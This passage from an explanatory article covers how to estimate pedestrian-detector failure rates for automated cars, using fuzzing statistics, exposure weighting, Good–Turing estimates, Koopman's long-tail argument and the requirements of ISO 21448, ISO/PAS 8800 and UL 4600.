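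Nobody seems to have a good correction yet. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for guided fuzzing on eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their own estimator was the most accurate of the three, but it was about 30 times too high on average. Overestimating is the safer error, but an estimate that far off is too inaccurate for deciding when to stop testing.

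Detector testers can avoid the problem because offline tests need few resources. They can use the guided search to find failures, then draw a separate random sample from a fixed range of settings and calculate both numbers from that sample alone.

### From the fuzzer's inputs to the road

Even a perfectly random sample of tests supports conclusions only about inputs that the fuzzer can produce. Böhme states this restriction explicitly for AFL. If a tester adds blur and fog to recordings in which nobody uses a wheelchair, 3,000 tests without a failure provide no bound on how often the detector misses wheelchair users. The number of inconsistencies that semSensFuzz found was still rising when testing ended, so there were more to find. If the number had levelled off, that would only have meant that more testing with the same three kinds of edit would find few new ones.

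The fuzzer also chooses how often each condition appears. To get a failure rate for the road, the tester has to weight each condition by its exposure, the share of real driving in which it occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and add them up:

failure rate = Σ w_i · λ_i

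where λ_i is the failure rate in cell i and w_i is that cell's share of real use.

In the following invented example, the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions. The third row counts only the misses above that 4%.

| | Partly hidden and backlit | Light rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrian encounters | 0.1% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 45% | 6% |
| Extra misses per million encounters | 410 | 2,000 |
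| Extra misses that end in a collision | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra collisions per million encounters | 8.2 | 2 |

Light rain causes almost five times as many extra misses as partly hidden pedestrians do, although the hidden pedestrians are a much more dramatic failure mode. But a partly hidden pedestrian may step out close to the car, where a miss is more dangerous, and with these numbers this rarer condition causes four times as many collisions as light rain. The share of misses that lead to collisions has to come from closed-loop tests or road data, because offline results only loosely predicted how the Passat behaved on the street.

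The exposure figure is easy to get wrong. If 5% of pedestrians are partly hidden and 2% are backlit, multiplying the two gives the 0.1% in the table, but that figure is correct only if the conditions are independent. If both are common on busy streets in the late afternoon, perhaps 10% of the partly hidden pedestrians are backlit. The exposure would then be 0.5%, and the combination would cause 2,050 extra misses, slightly more than the rain.

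Zhao and colleagues also calculate how uncertainty in the exposure and the miss rate affects the result. Suppose the exposure of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points and the miss rate of 45% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. By their formula, the condition accounts for 450 misses per million encounters, with a standard error of about 230, and 94% of the variance comes from the exposure. Counting backlit pedestrians in ordinary road recordings would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than running more test images.

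Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional points and 62,500 cells. It would be much harder to apply to street images, since ten factors with five levels each make 9.8 million cells, most of them empty. A detector tester therefore has to use a few broad conditions and accept that the miss rate varies within each. The method also assumes that the dataset represents real use, which they admit may not hold, because developers often balance their data across categories.

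Testing conditions only as often as they occur on the road would be inefficient, because 10,000 random encounters would include only about ten partly hidden and backlit pedestrians. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same problem for one car following another, where almost all random tests may be of safe cases. A standard solution is to test the rare condition far more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards. If the condition occurs in 0.1% of encounters but in half of the test images, each failure among those images gets a weight of 0.1% / 50% = 1/500. This works only when testers know how often the condition occurs on the road.

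For conditions nobody has thought of, a Good–Turing estimate is more useful on randomly chosen road recordings than on fuzzed images. If 50,000 such recordings contain 400 combinations of weather, light and road users that each appear only once, the estimate is that about 0.8% of driving takes place in combinations missing from the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts conditions that appear in the data, but fewer times than a chosen minimum.

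### One hundred thousand kinds of surprise

Philip Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that there may be too many rare events to find and fix one by one. In slides for a NASA workshop, he imagines a fleet that drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. He then compares two worlds:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
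|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing everything seen | very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, fixing about 1,000 problems makes the car hardly any safer. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car safe enough.

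The best reply uses the species estimates. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the chance of a new discovery can be estimated without listing the species, whatever the mix of common and rare ones. Both of Koopman's fleets meet about 1,000 surprises, but hardly any kind of surprise appears exactly once in the first world, while about 990 kinds do in the second. For the second world, Good–Turing therefore gives about 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is the rate that remains after the repairs. The developer can therefore tell the two worlds apart and knows not to release the car in the second.

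This addresses the worry that a developer could be in the second world without noticing. It doesn't make the car safer, and it requires a billion representative miles with a reliable record of every surprise. Fuzzed images cannot replace those miles.

This argument may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Uber's fix for objects that change class, for example, should help with any road user that is hard to classify. But to halve the rate in the second world, 1,000 repairs would have to remove 50,000 kinds of surprise, an average of 50 each. Koopman accepts in his post that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Perturbation tests can measure how far a repair generalizes by varying the scene that prompted it.

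Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero", provided that companies get serious about how well it works. A car that can't interpret a situation can stop and request help from a person, even if its developers never foresaw that situation. But the car must first detect that it needs help, and it may not do so if its detector misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road.

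### What the safety standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A typical case is a detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults such as a broken camera.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) outlines the standard's process. The developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, looks for triggering conditions such as a low sun, and estimates how likely they are to cause harm. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the system. Testing then covers the known hazardous scenarios and is also used to search for unknown ones, and monitoring continues once the cars are on the road. Fuzz testing can be used to search for both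 triggering conditions and unknown scenarios.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), when developers use exposure to argue that a risk is low, the standard requires them to account for any dependence between the scenario and the triggering condition, as with the partly hidden and backlit pedestrians. Developers must also show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

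The developer decides how low the remaining risk must be. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the SOTIF standard gives no figures for the permitted number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The criteria may be qualitative, although *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard mostly emphasizes quantitative ones, such as causing less harm than human drivers do.

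A numerical criterion is used to set a validation target, which is the amount of testing required. If a developer accepts one dangerous miss per 10 million kilometres, the rule of three requires 30 million representative kilometres without one. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide such criteria among classes of scenario. If low sun made up 5% of driving and these misses never happened in other conditions, 1.5 million kilometres in low sun without a dangerous miss would be enough.

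Koopman's argument applies to this process too. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which he co-wrote, warns that if there are enough rare triggering conditions, finding a sufficient share of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford.

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL says the standard prescribes the topics the argument must address.

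ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors in an AI system's output. It describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument but, according to ISO, does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. The contents list of the 2024 draft includes a section on metrics and "threshold design", which suggests that developers work out their own thresholds.

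ISO 21448 is in its first edition, from June 2022, and so is ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024. UL 4600 is apparently in its third, from March 2023. ISO's entry for the new edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows that it reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 text will probably apply for some time.

None of the three appears to require perturbation tests specifically or to set a pass mark for a detector. *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, a trade article from All About Industries, calls robustness tests "indispensable" under ISO/PAS 8800, but that is weaker than requiring a particular test. A developer who cites 3,000 clean fog images in a safety case therefore has to justify the number of images, the thickness of the fog and its resemblance to real fog, and an assessor may reject any of these justifications.
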